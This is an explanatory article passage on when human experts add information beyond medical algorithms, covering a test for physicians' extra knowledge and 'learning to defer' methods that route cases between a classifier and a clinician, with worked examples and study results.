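If the physician had no relevant information beyond the score, we would expect about 20 per cent in both rows. To check whether the difference could be luck, you can shuffle her 100 decisions among the patients at random many times. Fewer than three in 1,000 shuffles would assign admission to 14 or more of the 20 patients who needed treatment, so she almost certainly had relevant information beyond the score.

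We could not have seen this from her accuracy alone. She made 32 mistakes, and sending everyone home would have led to only 20, but all 20 would have been patients who needed treatment. If an unnecessary admission causes one unit of harm and sending home a patient who needs treatment causes four, then sending everyone home causes 80 units, and so does admitting everyone. The physician's decisions caused 50 (26 from unnecessary admissions and 24 from the six patients she missed). The hospital would therefore be wrong to replace her with the score just because the score makes fewer mistakes.

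Alur reports a real case of this kind. Physicians in the emergency department of a large academic hospital system had to decide whether to admit patients with acute bleeding in the stomach or gut. A standard tool, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, did modestly better than the physicians overall. When set to miss about as few patients who needed hospital care as the physicians did, it would have sent home many more of those who did not need it. Yet there was strong evidence that the physicians could reliably distinguish between patients with identical scores.

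This result shows that the physicians had information missing from the score, but not where they got it. They may have noticed how a patient looked, or read something in the medical record that a better algorithm could also use. Alur also warns that the method doesn't account for decisions that affect the outcome. If doctors give a treatment more readily to admitted patients, more of those patients will seem to have needed it, and the physician will appear to have known more than she did.

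No two X-rays are identical, so the test needs a broader idea of what looks the same to an algorithm. Alur and colleagues call a group of cases *S* indistinguishable if no model in a chosen class has much predictive power within it:

|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y*)| ≤ *α* within *S*, for every model *f* in the class

Here *X* is the algorithm's input, *Y* is the outcome, and *α* is a small number. The covariance, Cov, measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, and is 0 if neither helps predict the other with a straight-line rule. In the same group of 100 patients, the covariance between the expert's judgement and the outcome is the share who were admitted and needed treatment, minus the product of the share admitted and the share who needed treatment: 0.14 − 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.06.

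They prove that using the expert's judgement within such a group lowers the average squared error by at least four times the square of this covariance, apart from a small allowance for *α*. In the example, the guaranteed reduction is 0.0144. Predicting 20 per cent for everyone gives an average squared error of 0.160. Predicting 35 per cent for the patients she admitted and 10 per cent for those she sent home lowers it to 0.145, a reduction of 0.015, which is slightly more than guaranteed.

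When they applied this method to X-rays of collapsed lungs, the algorithms were more accurate on average, but radiologists' judgements could improve the predictions for nearly 30 per cent of patients. These patients could be identified in advance, so a clinic can know when to ask for a radiologist's opinion, which is more useful than knowing only that its experts have some unspecified skill. This doesn't mean that the radiologist should overrule the algorithm whenever they disagree about these patients, because the method combines her judgement with the expected rate of disease.

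### Learning to defer

If experts are poor at choosing when to override, a second model could choose for them. In a method called learning to defer, developers train a classifier together with a "rejector", which decides whether the classifier or the expert handles each case. "Defer" here means the software hands the decision to a person, the reverse of the deference discussed so far.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, define the loss, the quantity that training should make as small as possible, for the classifier and the expert together. In words, it is the share of cases in which whoever gave the final answer was wrong. In symbols:

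*L*(*h*, *r*) = average of [1(*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*) × 1(*r*(*x*) = 0) + 1(*m* ≠ *y*) × 1(*r*(*x*) = 1)]

For a case *x*, the classifier's answer is *h*(*x*), the expert's is *m*, and the right answer is *y*. The rejector's output *r*(*x*) is 0 if the classifier keeps the case and 1 if the expert gets it. The symbol 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The loss is lowest if the rejector sends the expert every case she is at least as likely as the classifier to get right. A clinic can add a penalty for using the expert's time, and the rejector will then send her a case only if her advantage outweighs the penalty.

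Suppose a clinic has three kinds of photograph:

| | Cases | Classifier right | Dermatologist right | Who should answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary moles | 700 | 97% | 90% | Classifier |
| Scarred moles | 200 | 70% | 85% | Dermatologist |
| Lesions under a nail | 100 | 60% | 55% | Classifier |

The classifier alone would be right 879 times and the dermatologist alone 855 times. With the scarred moles passed to her, they would be right 909 times together, a loss of 0.091. The classifier is least accurate on nails, but passing those to her as well would reduce the total to 904, because she is even worse at them. The rejector therefore has to know where the expert is good, as well as where the classifier is weak. (A sensible clinic would send the nails to somebody else.)

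This loss is hard to minimise directly because it jumps whenever an answer changes from right to wrong. Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smoother one by treating "pass to the expert" as one more possible answer. The network divides a total of 1 among all the answers, and the loss for a case is:

−log *p*(right answer) − 1(*m* = *y*) × log *p*(pass)

The first term penalises the network for assigning a small share to the right answer. The second applies only when the expert was right, and penalises the network for assigning a small share to "pass". With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimising this loss provably leads to the same decisions as minimising the original loss.

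Training the classifier and the rejector together also lets the classifier specialise. Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of cases, and the expert is always right on the first. A simple classifier trained to fit both groups does badly on each. If the rejector sends the first group to the expert, the classifier only has to fit the second. Their chest X-ray experiments used simulated experts, so they didn't test how well the method would work with real radiologists.

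The method needs a record of the expert's answers to many cases for which the right answers are known, but not her reasons or whatever else she knew about the patients. The rejector learns only how often she is right about cases that look alike in the classifier's data, which is a problem when her advantage comes from something not in that data. Among the 700 ordinary moles, the classifier makes 21 mistakes. Suppose that in ten of those cases the patient would have told the dermatologist something that revealed the mistake. The photographs look like all the others, so the rejector leaves those cases to the classifier and she never meets the patients. Passing her all 700 to catch the ten would be worse, since she would make 70 mistakes. The rejector can learn that she is good with scars, but it can't pick out a broken-leg case that doesn't show in the data.

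Bias in the record can also skew the rejector. If the "right" answers come from colleagues who share the expert's mistakes, her mistakes will be counted as correct, and the rejector will send her the cases she tends to get wrong. For example, a rejector trained on radiologists' grades of knee arthritis might send Black patients to a radiologist because she agrees with the standard grade, even though that grade misses some of the causes of their pain.

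The loss also assumes that the expert will be as accurate on the cases she receives as she was in the record. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) question this in *Too Much of the Same*. They used chest X-rays to test three methods of learning to defer. Only about 3 per cent of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the system sent the expert roughly 10 per cent of all cases, these included 38 to 48 per cent of the collapsed lungs. An expert working with such a system would see a very different mix of patients from the one she was used to.

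Pesenti and colleagues tested whether the mix matters by asking 226 people to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. When half the pictures were smooth, participants classified 72 per cent of the smooth ones correctly. When 90 per cent were smooth, they classified only 62 per cent of them correctly, and the same thing happened in reverse when most were not smooth. The researchers suspect that people who had given the same answer many times in a row began to doubt it and switched. The participants weren't experts, and nobody had told them what mix to expect or whether their answers were right, so the effect on a dermatologist might be smaller.

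Even a moderate effect could make the rejector's choice wrong. If the dermatologist's accuracy on scarred moles fell from 85 to 68 per cent once she saw little else, those cases should have stayed with the classifier, which is 70 per cent accurate. The clinic would have to measure her accuracy on the cases the system sends her, because her earlier record wouldn't show the drop.
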